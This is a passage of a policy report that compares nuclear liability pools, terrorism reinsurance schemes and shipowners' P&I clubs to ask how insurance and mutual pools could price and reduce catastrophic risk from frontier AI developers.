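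Exclusive liability would be easier to copy, at least in principle. ANI's policy covers the plant's owner and almost anyone else who helped cause the accident, including suppliers, so all the victims' claims fall under one policy. Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, which keeps insurers from paying for the same accident several times. A similar rule for AI could make the developer's policy pay for a catastrophe and exclude it from everyone else's, which would end much of the uncertainty about silent cover.

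But a business that deploys an AI agent usually has more influence over the agent's behavior than a pump manufacturer has over a reactor. The business may decide which accounts the agent can open and whether a person checks its work. If the developer's insurance paid for everything, the business would have less reason to be careful. The developer could try to recover some of the cost through its contracts, but not from a stranger who had downloaded its model and removed the safeguards.

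Deliberate misuse is the hardest part of the nuclear model to apply to AI. ANI's policies cover sabotage and terrorism, but an attacker has to get past a reactor's guards and physical barriers, whereas anyone with an account can try to misuse an AI model. Even with these protections, ANI can offer terrorism cover only because the federal government reinsures it. If that support ended, ANI would probably replace its separate limits with a single limit for the whole industry, as it did after September 11.

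## What have terrorism pools done to prices and precautions?

The federal support behind American Nuclear Insurers' terrorism cover comes from a 2002 law that applies to commercial insurers generally. Congress passed it because insurers had stopped covering terrorism, a risk with enormous possible losses and almost no useful history. Britain, France and Australia faced the same problem and built pools. These schemes have mostly kept cover on sale but have done much less to reward precautions.

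### When insurers stopped covering terrorism

Before September 2001, standard commercial policies covered terrorism (Hemenway, 2026, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*), often only because nobody had thought to exclude it. Insurers had charged little or nothing for this silent cover, the kind that many AI losses fall under today. The September 11 attacks cost them more than $30 billion, of which reinsurers paid roughly two-thirds.

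Reinsurers began to exclude terrorism from the contracts they renewed in January 2002. Ordinary insurers could no longer pass the risk on, so they asked state regulators for permission to exclude it too, and within months about 45 states had agreed. Insurers are now getting approval for AI exclusions in much the same way, but before a catastrophe.

After the September 11 attacks, terrorism cover was very expensive where insurers still sold it. Chicago's O'Hare airport had paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of cover, or about 0.02 percent of the limit. Afterwards, insurers offered it $150 million of cover for $6.9 million a year, or 4.6 percent. At that rate, about 22 years of premiums would add up to the full limit. The insurers that Trout asked about frontier AI wanted somewhat more, 6 to 10 percent.

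The price of terrorism insurance later fell sharply, and most large American companies came to pay a few percent of their property premium for it. Insurance for frontier AI developers might also become cheaper after the first quotes. But terrorism insurance became cheaper partly because the United States did not suffer another attack on the scale of September 11, and AI insurers can't count on similar luck.

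The withdrawal of cover affected airlines first. Within days of the attacks, insurers gave them a week's notice of sharp cuts to cover for harm that hijackers or other attackers did to people on the ground. Airlines could not fly without this cover, so governments provided it. The US government kept selling it to American airlines until 2014.

Construction suffered too, because banks often refuse to lend against an uninsured building. In 2002 the Real Estate Roundtable, a property industry group, reported that the lack of terrorism cover had delayed or stopped more than $15 billion of projects. The group was lobbying for federal help at the time, and some of those projects might have stalled anyway in a weak economy.

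### How the American backstop works

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers, who can refuse it. Insurers set their own prices, subject to state rules. After an attack, the Treasury decides whether it counts as terrorism under the Act. The government helps pay only if the industry's insured losses exceed $200 million.

Each insurer then pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of the premiums it collected the year before in the types of insurance the Act covers. It also pays 20 percent of its losses above the deductible, and the government pays the other 80 percent.

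Suppose an insurer collected $1 billion in those premiums and owes $700 million after an attack. It pays the first $200 million and $100 million of the remaining $500 million. The government pays the other $400 million.

The Treasury can recover that money afterward through a surcharge on commercial insurance premiums. It must recover 140 percent of what it spent if the industry's total losses stay below a threshold, now more than $40 billion. If the insurer in the example were the only one with losses, the surcharge would raise $560 million. Above the threshold, the Treasury can choose whether to recover the rest.

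The surcharge is charged after a loss, like the second layer of nuclear cover, but the insurers' customers pay it. It is also a uniform price per unit of size, so an office with guards and barriers pays the same percentage as one without them, even if neither had bought terrorism cover.

Once insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor insurers that have paid their deductibles owe anything more, and policyholders share the money available.

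The program's current authority runs to the end of 2027. *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that by late September 2026 the House and the Senate had both approved seven-year extensions, but their bills differed on key thresholds. The House vote was 373 to 15, according to *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty* (Recamara, 2026). Congress had still not finished work on the extension on December 7, when Newsroom America reported that the House would vote on terrorism insurance the next day.

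### Has free reinsurance made owners careless?

The American government charges insurers nothing in advance for this protection, so an insurer with most of its clients in Manhattan pays no more upfront than one whose clients are scattered across small towns. This pricing gives insurers no reason to spread out their risks.

Free reinsurance could also weaken insurers' incentive to encourage precautions. If a precaution prevents $100,000 of expected losses above an insurer's deductible, the insurer saves only $20,000, so it has little reason to offer a discount larger than that. Below the deductible, it keeps the whole saving. An insurer with a $200 million deductible would pay for most attacks on a single building without federal help, so the weaker incentive should matter mainly for very large attacks.

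The program does not seem to have discouraged companies from buying insurance. In surveys by the broker Marsh, the share of large American companies with terrorism cover rose from 27 percent in 2003 to nearly 60 percent in 2005. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) cite reports in which the Congressional Research Service and the Treasury credit the program with strengthening the private market. The Treasury runs the program, so its assessment deserves some caution. Demand might have grown even without the program, as insurers recovered and developed better models.

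Investors reacted less favorably while Congress was debating the law. *An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance* (Brown, Cummins, Lewis and Wei, 2004) studied share prices around 13 events that led to its passage. Prices mostly fell in the industries the law was supposed to help, including construction, transport and property. Investors may have expected the law to crowd out better private solutions, or they may have been hoping for a more generous bailout after the next attack.

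There is much less evidence about precautions than about prices. Congress introduced the terrorism program in every state at once, so researchers have no unaffected states for comparison. Attacks are also too rare for researchers to detect an effect by counting them, and companies publish little about their security.

More private security may not always be better. Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2005), in *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism*, point out that terrorists may respond to a well-defended building by attacking a weaker one, which shifts part of the danger to somebody else. On this argument, a subsidy that slightly discourages private security could do some good. It would still do harm if it discouraged precautions that make every attack less damaging, such as stronger glass or better evacuation plans.

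### How Britain's Pool Re changed its prices

British insurers set up Pool Re in 1993 in response to IRA bombings. It is a mutual owned by more than 100 insurers.

Unlike American insurers, Pool Re pays the government for its support. It has never used the government's guarantee, and by March 2026 it had paid the Treasury £2.37 billion (Pool Re, 2026). That is more than its total claims since 1993, which came to £1.68 billion after adjustment for inflation (Pool Re, *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–2025*, 2025).

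Pool Re would also borrow from the government only after its other sources of money, about £13.1 billion in total, had run out. Members pay the first part of any loss. Pool Re can then draw on its own £7.4 billion fund, £2.75 billion of private reinsurance and £100 million from a catastrophe bond, whose investors lose their money if a large attack happens. After that, it can use the premiums already paid to the Treasury.

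Insurers don't have to join Pool Re, but members can't choose which risks to give it. Under Pool Re's scheme guide (2024), they must offer terrorism cover to any commercial property client that asks, and must reinsure all their eligible terrorism business with the pool. An insurer therefore can't keep suburban warehouses for itself and send Pool Re only the towers in central London. The guide describes these rules as protection against adverse selection. A pool of AI developers could have a similar rule, so that a member couldn't insure only its most dangerous models there and the rest through a captive.

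Until 2025, Pool Re set its rates for property damage by which of four postcode zones a building was in, and used one rate for business interruption everywhere. Pool Re's *Members Note* (2024) criticized this tariff because it ignored the size and shape of an insurer's whole portfolio. Two insurers could pay the same total even if one had all its buildings on a single street, where one bomb could damage them all.

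In April 2025 Pool Re began to charge each insurer an individual premium. It estimates the risk of the insurer's entire portfolio with an actuarial model and adjusts the result to avoid sudden changes. According to the guide, this smoothing also helps "to maintain pooling." Members still share large losses, but their premiums depend more on the risk they bring. This blend of pooled and individual pricing is like the one that would have persuaded developer D to adopt its monitoring.

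Members can also lower their premium by keeping more of the risk than the minimum Pool Re sets for each of them. The total they keep rose from £275 million before the reform to £452 million after it and £536 million in April 2026. Pool Re kept the common fund but put more pressure on insurers to understand their own risk.

### Discounts for security and for taking part

The British pool has offered a small discount for security. In 2018 it introduced a self-assessment for medium and large businesses, and Insurance Journal (2018) reported that those with effective precautions could save 5 percent of their premium. A leaflet from Pool Re (2022) put the discount at 10 percent. At that rate, a business that paid £10,000 a year for terrorism cover would have saved £1,000, which might pay for some staff training but not for barriers or guards.

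The guide to the new scheme lists standard discounts only for policies that cap the insurer's losses. Pool Re now prices an insurer's whole portfolio, so better security at one building would hardly change the insurer's bill anyway. The insurer could still charge that building's owner less, since Pool Re's members are now freer to set their own prices. In the 2026 report, Pool Re's chief underwriting officer, Jonathan Gray, suggested that underwriters might one day use a security rating for venues if the security industry created one. Pool Re's prices have therefore become more individual for insurers, but they may have become less closely tied to the precautions a building's owner takes.

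A government guarantee can make insurance available without persuading people to buy it. About 95 percent of small and medium-sized British businesses have no terrorism insurance, even though the government has guaranteed Pool Re for three decades. Many don't realize that their ordinary policy excludes terrorism. Pool Re's newest discount, introduced in April 2026, is for insurers that include terrorism cover as standard in small businesses' policies, at little or no extra cost.

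France and Australia avoid this problem by law. French property policies must include terrorism cover, and insurers in the national trade association must share the large risks through a pool called GAREAT, which has an unlimited state guarantee. Australian law cancels the terrorism exclusions in eligible commercial property policies if the government declares a terrorist incident. Insurers can choose to buy protection from the state-owned Australian Reinsurance Pool Corporation, but those that don't must bear the losses themselves.

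Both pools charge insurers a percentage of the ordinary property premium. The French rates rise with the insured value. At first they ranged from 6 percent for the smallest risks in the large-risk pool to 18 percent for those above €50 million. The Australian rates depend on the postcode. A 2016 revision set them at 16 percent in the centers of the biggest cities, 5.3 percent in other urban areas and 2.6 percent elsewhere.

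| Scheme | Must insurers take part? | What determines the price of the pool or backstop | Credit for a building's security |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | They must offer cover | No price in advance; a surcharge at a uniform rate after an attack | None |
| Britain | No, but members must reinsure all eligible business | A model of each insurer's portfolio, its chosen retention, and smoothing | Up to 10% in 2022; not among the standard discounts since 2025 |
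| France | Yes for large risks, if they belong to the trade association | The property premium and the insured value | None in the standard rates |
| Australia | No, but the law cancels their exclusions | The property premium and the postcode | None in the standard rates |

Britain has moved furthest toward risk-based prices, but even Pool Re's model mostly reflects the location and value of buildings, which owners can't easily change. The size and location factors in nuclear premiums are similar.

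### Asking insurers about an attack that never happened

The American program also collects estimates of possible losses. Each year, as part of the Treasury's "data call", its Federal Insurance Office describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers estimate what it would cost them. Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, and two co-authors proposed in August 2026 that the government run the same kind of exercise for AI catastrophes.

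In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and blow it up over several data centers in Virginia. At about the same time, they use malware to attack a large cloud provider. The Treasury gives insurers the coordinates of the crash and the types of buildings affected, and tells them to assume that the cloud service returns within 168 hours.

Each insurer works out its total losses, including property damage and disability claims. It then calculates whether they exceed its deductible and, if so, how much of the excess it and the government would each pay. Before the Treasury sees the results, a contractor combines them and removes the insurers' names.

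Since 2017, insurers that earn at least $10 million from the relevant types of insurance have had to take part. At least 90 percent respond. Carpenter and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 700 companies took part in 2017, compared with 57 in a similar exercise at Lloyd's of London in 2023. They estimate that the program spends $4 million to $7 million a year.

For an AI version, they would have officials write scenarios such as a financial meltdown or the collapse of important infrastructure. They accept that AI disasters could be larger and harder to predict than terrorist attacks, and that one AI disaster could set off another. But they argue that insurers can reuse much of their existing knowledge, because a power failure costs about the same whether or not an AI system caused it. They expect insurers' estimates to calm exaggerated fears as well as identify real dangers.

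That last claim is the weakest. An insurer estimating the cost of a scenario has to assume that the scenario happens, however unlikely it is. The estimate might show that a frightening scenario would cost less than people thought, but not that it is implausible.

### What the estimates would reveal

An AI data call would be most useful for measuring how large a loss could be and who would pay it. Congress could learn this about terrorism from models, without waiting for an attack. One modeled attack on nuclear power plants produced total losses of more than $240 billion. If insurers owed all of that, the $100 billion cap would leave more than $140 billion unpaid.

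The exercise would also make insurers decide whether their existing policies cover AI. If a coding agent brought down a major technology platform, an insurer would have to check which of its cyber, liability and business interruption policies would pay. Many insurers may never have added up what they could owe for a single event under policies that neither mention nor exclude AI.

Combining insurers' answers could reveal concentrations of risk that no insurer can see alone. Suppose 20 insurers each expect to pay $500 million after such an outage, and 15 of them plan to recover $400 million each from the same reinsurer. Each of the 15 expects to lose only $100 million, but the reinsurer would owe $6 billion. An AI data call would need an explicit question about shared reinsurers, because the problem might not show up in anonymous totals.

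Hundreds of estimates are not necessarily more reliable than a few. Carpenter and colleagues report that Moody's is developing a commercial tool for these calculations. If most insurers used it, their estimates would share its errors, and agreement between them would be weaker evidence of accuracy than it seemed.

Even accurate estimates of the size of a loss would not be enough to set an individual premium, which also depends on how likely the loss is. Developers A and E could each cause a $2 billion loss, so insurers would give the same estimate for both, although E is nine times as likely to cause one. The exercise would leave insurers as uncertain as before about these probabilities, because there is no AI loss data to estimate them from.

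The Treasury could learn a little about precautions by asking insurers to estimate losses in two versions of the scenario, one in which a developer shuts down its faulty agents within an hour and one in which this takes a week. If the estimates were $200 million and $2 billion, insurers would know that a fast, reliable shutdown was worth paying for. But they would have to inspect each developer to find out which ones could manage it and which were less likely to need it.

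### Who controls the risk

Whether terrorists attack an office tower depends mostly on the terrorists, the police and the intelligence services. The owner can limit the damage and perhaps make the building a less attractive target, but has little other influence over the threat. Charging every owner the same price therefore misses few chances to prevent attacks, and governments have had good reason to care more about keeping cover available than about matching prices to risk.

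An AI developer has far more control over its risk than a business insured against terrorism. It decides how to train a model, how closely to monitor it and when to release it. An accident caused by one of its own agents may involve no outside attacker. Uniform premiums do little harm to society in terrorism insurance, but they could discourage many worthwhile precautions at an AI company.

Deliberate misuse is closer to terrorism, because the attacker chooses a target. Suppose developer D adds safeguards that stop criminals from doing $10 million of expected harm a year with its model, but the criminals do $6 million of that harm with a rival's model instead. Total expected harm falls by only $4 million a year. If D paid an accurate individual premium, it would save $10 million, so it might spend $9 million on the safeguards, more than twice what they are worth to society. In a pool of five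 developers with equal shares, D would save $800,000, a fifth of the $4 million reduction in the pool's losses, and might refuse to spend even $1 million.

Neither price gives D the right incentive here. Requiring similar safeguards at every developer in the pool would work better, because criminals could not avoid them by switching to another member's model. They could still use models from outside the pool, including any whose weights they had already downloaded.

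## Can rival developers insure and police one another?

An insurer owned by the developers could require the same safeguards from all of them, but they compete with each other for customers. Shipowners have insured one another since 1855, and their arrangement depends on outside money, detailed rules against undercutting and some public scrutiny.

### What changes when policyholders own the insurer

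| | Mutual insurer | Investor-owned insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | The policyholders | Shareholders |
| Surplus after a good year | Goes back to members or into reserves | Belongs to shareholders |
| Shortfall after a bad year | Comes from reserves, then often from further calls on members | Comes from shareholders' capital |
| Admission | Members' representatives set the terms | Managers accept clients they expect to profit from |

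If an investor-owned insurer charges a developer too little for its cover, the insurer's shareholders lose money. In a mutual, the other member developers lose it, so they have a reason to care how well the insurer assesses that developer's risk.

Trout reports that scholars agree mutuals cause less moral hazard and prevent losses better than investor-owned insurers. Part of the argument comes from a 1985 comparison of the two forms by the legal scholar Henry Hansmann. Members who own their insurer have fewer conflicts of interest with it, and they keep the savings from any safety research it funds. Trout also cites Hansmann and a 1995 paper by the economists Bruce Smith and Michael Stutzer for the idea that a mutual and its members know more about each other. This lets the mutual price risk more accurately and makes it harder for members to cheat. Peer pressure also helps enforce the rules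 at little expense.

The evidence that mutuals make their members safer is mostly case studies. Trout finds that nearly all the best-known examples of insurers acting like regulators involve mutuals, and cites research on law firms, police departments and nuclear plants. But a list of successes leaves out any mutuals that failed to make anyone safer. Mutuals also tend to serve a single industry, so their expertise may matter more than their ownership. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, belongs to investor-owned companies, and its engineers also inspect plants closely.

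Having only one insurer may also encourage prevention. When several insurers compete, one can pay to make a client safer and then lose that client to a rival with a lower price. Trout cites a study of Swiss building insurance as evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in prevention.

### How shipowners set each other's rates

*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) traces shipowners' mutual insurers to an 1854 British law that exposed owners to new claims, such as those for injured crew. Ordinary insurers did not want to cover these claims, so owners formed what became protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs. A club pays when a member's ship injures people, spills oil or damages someone else's property. The twelve clubs in the International Group cover about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage.

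The International Group of P&I Clubs' *International Group Agreement 2023* (2023) sets out the clubs' joint rules. Under these rules, a reasonable premium has to cover the owner's expected claims, a contribution to the claims that clubs share, and the cost of reinsurance. To estimate expected claims, a club looks at the owner's past claims and at the ship's type, routes, crew and flag. According to the agreement, a fair assessment takes years.

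P&I clubs combine uniform premium changes with increases based on each member's record. For 2026–27, West P&I added 5 percent to every member's premium and planned further increases for members with bad records.

A shipowner with a bad record can't hide it by changing clubs. The new club must ask the old one for the record and can't insure the ship if the owner refuses to release that record. If the owner commits to the move by September 30, nearly five months before the usual renewal date, the new club can charge any price that isn't "unreasonably low." After September 30, it generally can't charge less than the old club would have.

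For two years, a club that breaks these rules would have to pay up to $150 million of a claim on that ship by itself, instead of the usual $10 million. This arrangement partly addresses the problem of rival insurers luring away a pool's safer members, but it also protects clubs from competition.

### Who pays for a very large claim

Gard's *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year* (2025) gives the current layers. Gard is the largest of the clubs.

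| Part of the claim | Who pays | What the price depends on |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | The shipowner's own club | The owner's record and ships |
| $10 million to $100 million | All the clubs | Partly each club's record of large claims |
| $100 million to $2.35 billion | Reinsurers and Hydra, the clubs' own captive | Tonnage and type of ship |
| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | Reinsurers | Tonnage and type of ship |
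| Above $3.35 billion | Shipowners, through "overspill" calls | Collected only after a loss |

The second layer gives clubs a reason to be careful about whom they admit. West P&I's *Report and Accounts 2026* (2026) puts the club's share of other clubs' pooled claims at 7.63 percent, which was low because West had recently brought few large claims to the pool. At that rate, West would pay about $6.9 million toward another club's $100 million claim.

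Shipowners, like reactor owners, pay individual prices for the first layer of cover and more uniform prices for the layers above. For reinsurance in 2026, owners of container ships pay $1.02 per gross ton, up 15 percent, and owners of dry cargo ships pay $0.58, down 5 percent. The owner of a container ship of 100,000 gross tons therefore pays about $102,000 a year, however well the ship is run.

The clubs would pay only $100 million of a $2 billion claim, and Hydra would add at most about $104 million. Outside reinsurers would pay nearly 90 percent. An AI mutual that copied the clubs' rules but couldn't buy reinsurance would leave its members with a far larger share of each loss.

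A shipowner's premium is only an estimate of what the owner will owe. If claims exceed expectations, the owner's club can make a supplementary call, the shipping version of a retrospective assessment. An owner who leaves the club can pay a "release call" to end this liability, except for overspill calls, or offer a bank guarantee instead. West P&I set the release call for 2026–27 at 15 percent, so an owner with a $1 million premium would pay $150,000 to settle that year.

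### The bridge that used up the reinsurance

In March 2024 the container ship Dali hit Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge, which collapsed. Maryland settled with the ship's owner and operator for $2.25 billion, according to the state Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026). *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the clubs expected the whole claim to cost more than $2.8 billion. It was the first claim to reach the overspill layer.

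The clubs had bought reinsurance for that layer, so they have not yet had to make an overspill call. But one reinsurer at first refused to pay $180 million, and the clubs advanced the money until it agreed. They could do this because they hold $6.8 billion in reserves. A new AI mutual would have no such reserves, so a similar dispute could force it to collect from its members at once.

About $300 million of the overspill reinsurance remains, and in its *P&I Mid-Year Review 2026* (2026), the insurance broker Gallagher expects the cost of the claim to rise further. Gallagher thinks the clubs could absorb an overspill between them, though some more easily than others.

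### What inspections and expulsion achieve

Clubs also inspect ships and advise owners on safety. According to Afroze, they can charge more or refuse cover if a member ignores their safety requirements. Many countries require ships to carry this insurance, so an owner that the clubs turn away may struggle to trade.

Afroze credits the clubs with substantial improvements in safety at sea, but does not compare their members with other shipowners. Governments tightened safety rules over the same period, so the clubs' contribution is hard to measure.

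Expelling a ship protects the other members but doesn't stop the ship from sailing. The Maritime Executive's *Though Balance Sheets are Strong, P&I Clubs Face Risk From Major Casualties* lists the "shadow fleet" among the clubs' current worries. These ships operate outside the normal system and may have no reliable insurance. An AI mutual would face a similar problem if it expelled a developer that had already published its model's weights.

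### Letting a rival look inside

A shipowners' club has many members, and few of them would gain much from another's misfortune, whereas five frontier developers would gain a great deal from each other's. Suppose a mutual's board makes one developer, D, delay a model for more tests, and D loses $100 million in profit to its four rivals. Each rival gains $25 million, which is more than the average member's expected loss for the year. The board might be right to insist on the tests, but D would have good reason to doubt its motives.

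D would also hesitate to show the mutual its security weaknesses, or its training methods, which could help competitors. Trout suggests that developers lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear companies do with their own safety body. But an OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would later go back to OpenAI. It would be safer for the mutual to employ its own inspectors and use the borrowed engineers to write general standards.

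The clubs already separate these roles to some extent. Shipowners on a club's board set its overall strategy, while professional managers assess individual members. An AI mutual could go further and show members' representatives only whether a rival met the standard. This would weaken peer pressure, because developers can't press D to fix a problem they don't know about. Nuclear plant owners could be more open with one another after Three Mile Island, since most served different regions and didn't compete for customers.

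The clubs send disputes over premiums to a committee of three. Each side picks one member from another club's nominees, and those two choose an independent third. In an AI mutual, anyone from another developer would be a competitor, so the whole committee would have to come from outside.

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, offers the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a model. FINRA writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, which fund it and must belong to it. Most of its directors must come from outside the industry, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve its major rules.

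Some of these protections came only after failures. In 1994 researchers found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit on each trade high. The dealers' own association was supposed to police them. The SEC then required more public representatives on the association's governing board. Independent directors are therefore a sensible precaution, but FINRA's record is weak evidence that they would be enough in a group of about a dozen powerful companies, the size Thomas expects for an AI body.

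### When cooperation looks like a cartel

Competitors who jointly set prices and refuse customers can easily break antitrust law. The European Commission exempted the clubs' agreement for ten years in 1985, then objected to parts of it in 1997. According to Mondaq, its objections included the limit on price competition and the requirement that every club offer the same amount of cover, although many shipowners wanted much less. The clubs lowered the common amount and clarified that each could offer different cover outside the pool.

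The Commission granted a second exemption in 1999, which expired in 2009. Europe then had a general exemption for insurers, but Maritime Professional's *UK Commission Formal Probe into Marine Insurance* reported that it applied only below market shares of 20 to 25 percent. The clubs had about 93 percent. A mutual of all the leading AI developers would have a similar problem under any exemption capped by market share.

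The European Commission opened another investigation in 2010. It covered the rules on quotations, release calls and outside insurers' access to the clubs' reinsurance, according to the International Group of P&I Clubs' *Review by the European Commission*. In *Antitrust* (2012), the Commission announced that it had closed the case because the evidence did not sufficiently confirm its concerns. It did not conclude that the agreement was harmless, and Lloyd's List's *International Group moves to boost competition* describes release calls as still controversial.

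Afroze wants a law to protect AI pools from antitrust claims and says the clubs have long had such protection. In Europe, though, the clubs have had no formal exemption since 2009 and have kept operating by changing their rules when regulators objected.

In the United States, the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts the business of insurance from most federal antitrust law where states regulate it. The exemption would probably help a mutual that shared claims data or set premiums. But it doesn't cover boycotts or coercion, and an agreement among developers about when to release their models may not count as insurance. Strong safety conditions would therefore be the hardest part to defend. Congress could solve this by authorizing the mutual and putting an agency in charge of it, as it did for FINRA.

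### Newcomers and the largest member

If the law required insurance and existing developers owned the only insurer, they could keep a new company out by refusing to cover it. Thomas thinks there is little danger of large AI companies writing rules to protect themselves, because a newcomer already needs billions of dollars for computing power and can afford to comply. That argument applies to expensive rules, but not to a refusal of compulsory insurance, which would shut out even a rich company.

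The mutual could publish its admission standards, accept anyone who meets them and allow appeals to a public agency. The same agency should review expulsions, since a developer that lost its cover would lose its business to the members that voted it out. The government could also keep another insurer available for companies that the mutual turned away. This could be a joint underwriting association, which would force ordinary insurers to offer cover. Trout proposes threatening to create one if developers fail to form a mutual.

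A pool needs the same capital after a member leaves, so its largest member could threaten to leave to get a lower premium or weaker safety conditions. Suppose one developer paid 40 percent of the example pool's $100 million in expected losses and $100 million in capital costs. If it left, the others' total bill would rise from $120 million to $160 million, because they would pay $60 million for their own expected losses and the full $100 million in capital costs.

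Leaving would also be expensive for that developer if it had to set aside $2 billion of its own, because its capital and expected losses would then cost $140 million a year. But a company that already holds far more cash than that might not count the full cost. The clubs discourage sudden departures with release calls and early commitment dates, and Gard has stayed in the International Group despite having more than a quarter of the market. Gard would still need reinsurance if it left, whereas a company like Alphabet might not. Trout's proposed ban on pure captives would stop such a company from insuring itself.

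Members might also agree to charge themselves too little. The clubs lost about $250 million on underwriting in 2025–26, but Gallagher says their $1.1 billion in investment income more than made up for it. An AI mutual with no reserves could not cover underwriting losses this way for long. Trout would require the insurer to have a high financial strength rating, such as an A from AM Best, to help it resist developers' pressure to lower prices. Outside reinsurers would also object to low prices if their own money was at risk.

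These checks seem to have kept the clubs solvent. The Royal Gazette reported that Gard's Bermuda company held more than three times the capital that European rules require. But a rating measures whether an insurer can pay its claims, so a mutual could earn a good one while requiring very little of its members.

### Why a single insurer might prefer low standards

In theory, a court decides whether a developer was negligent by asking whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented. D's monitoring passes that test, since it costs $8 million a year and prevents $15 million of expected harm. But courts mostly go by common practice instead, so Trout argues that one insurer covering the whole industry might prefer to keep standards low.

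Suppose all five developers each have a 1.5 percent yearly chance of a $2 billion accident, and none has adopted the monitoring. The total expected harm is $150 million a year, but a court that looks only at common practice finds none of them negligent, so the insurer pays for little besides lawyers.

If D then adopts the monitoring, a court might start to expect it of every developer, and the other four would then face $120 million a year in expected damages. An insurer covering only D would have no reason to object, but one covering all five would have a strong reason to discourage D. Trout warns that a monopoly insurer might even oppose outside pressure for higher standards.

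The insurer could instead persuade all five developers to adopt the monitoring together. Expected harm would fall to $75 million, but the developers would spend $40 million a year and save nothing on damages, because they weren't paying any before. In a mutual, the companies that would bear this cost also control the insurer. Shared ownership gives them a reason to watch each other, but it could also help them agree to do too little.

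Strict liability changes this because the insurer would pay for the harm whatever the common practice was. The same $40 million of monitoring would then save the members $75 million in damages, so the mutual would gain by raising the standard for everyone. Premiums would be higher than under negligence, but only because the insurance would cover harm that victims would otherwise bear themselves.

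American courts can reduce the danger under negligence by holding that a whole industry has been careless. In 1932, one court found a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios, although few tug owners supplied them. Trout adds that a monopoly insurer might still raise standards if losses were very high or unpredictable, or if compulsory insurance guaranteed it customers however safe developers became.

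A government that kept the negligence rule could have a public agency raise the standard instead. In Thomas's proposal, the agency would have the final say over the industry's rules, and could have the power to sue a developer if the industry body failed to act. The agency would have to know which precautions were worth their cost. Under strict liability, the agency could leave more of that judgment to the developers and their insurer, who would pay for their mistakes up to the limits of their cover and assets.

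## Which schemes have been proposed for frontier AI, and how does each set its price?

Most schemes proposed for frontier AI would make more money available after a disaster, but several do not specify how much each developer would pay. A useful test is whether a scheme would persuade developer D to adopt monitoring that costs $8 million a year and prevents $15 million of expected harm. The comparisons below ignore capital and running costs.

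### Compulsory cover for a few developers

In 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* proposed compulsory insurance for "critical AI occurrences", which are events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Developers would be strictly liable for them, up to a limit, and nobody else would be liable.

Trout later worked out what such a mandate should require. It would apply only to the few developers at the frontier, and each would need a policy with a limit of about $2 billion or more. The policy would have to cover dangers that insurers usually exclude, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, biological or nuclear harm, and failures that spread through widely used AI agents. If the law also covered smaller developers, the required limit could depend on how much they do.

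Insurers could more easily supply the cover required by a broader mandate with lower limits. Trout imagines requiring many developers and their business customers to buy about $100 million of cover against all kinds of harm. Insurers would compete for this business, but they would probably put little work into estimating catastrophic risk, which would be a small part of each policy. One insider told Trout that insurers might, at best, form a working group.

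Under the narrow mandate, ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell $2 billion of cover. Trout therefore proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to create a joint underwriting association if they do not. Trout thinks the association would probably spend less on prevention than a mutual.

The mandate sets how much cover D must buy but not the price. The monitoring could therefore save D as little as $3 million in a mutual with equal shares, or as much as $15 million with an accurate individual premium.

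In addition to pricing risk, the mutual that Trout, Kvist and Dattani proposed in September 2026 would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pool money for safety research. The three argue that courts are slow and poorly equipped to manage AI risk, and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

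A mutual could do all of this while charging every member the same price. But Trout and colleagues don't expect ordinary insurers to supply most of its money. Members would carry most of each loss themselves, so the rule for dividing it would matter a lot to them.

Critics also worry that a powerful insurer would lobby for weaker liability laws. Trout replies that courts tend to award higher damages against insured defendants, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found little sign that insurers influenced them. This is only modestly reassuring, because an insurer owned by the leading AI developers would have both an insurer's and a developer's reasons to lobby.

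### Making rivals pay what a bankrupt developer can't

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a scheme that could work without an insurer. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, every other frontier developer would have to help pay the rest. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman takes the idea from state guaranty associations, through which American insurers cover the claims of a failed competitor.

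Each developer's share would depend on its risk, which Friedman would estimate with a formula based on computing power, revenue from AI products and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model).

Suppose each of the five developers owns $1 billion and has no insurance. If D causes a $2 billion accident, it pays its entire $1 billion and the other four pay the rest. The monitoring saves D $7.5 million a year on its own losses, the same as it would without the scheme. Any further saving must come from paying a smaller share of its rivals' accidents.

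If the formula measured each developer's true chance of an accident, the monitoring would cut D's expected payments for its rivals from about $14.5 million to $9.2 million a year. D would save about $12.8 million in total and adopt the monitoring. But the monitoring would not change D's computing power, parameters or revenue, so a formula based on those would give D no further saving, and D would still turn the monitoring down. The FDIC, whose pricing Friedman takes as a model, also used examiners' ratings when it first charged riskier banks more, and an AI formula would need something similar.

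D's rivals could solve the problem themselves by paying D to adopt the monitoring. D would lose $500,000 a year on it, but the other four would save $7.5 million a year between them, so they could pay D $1 million and still come out well ahead. Friedman expects developers to make such agreements on shared safety tools, common practices and outside audits, and suggests an antitrust exemption to remove any doubt that they are legal.

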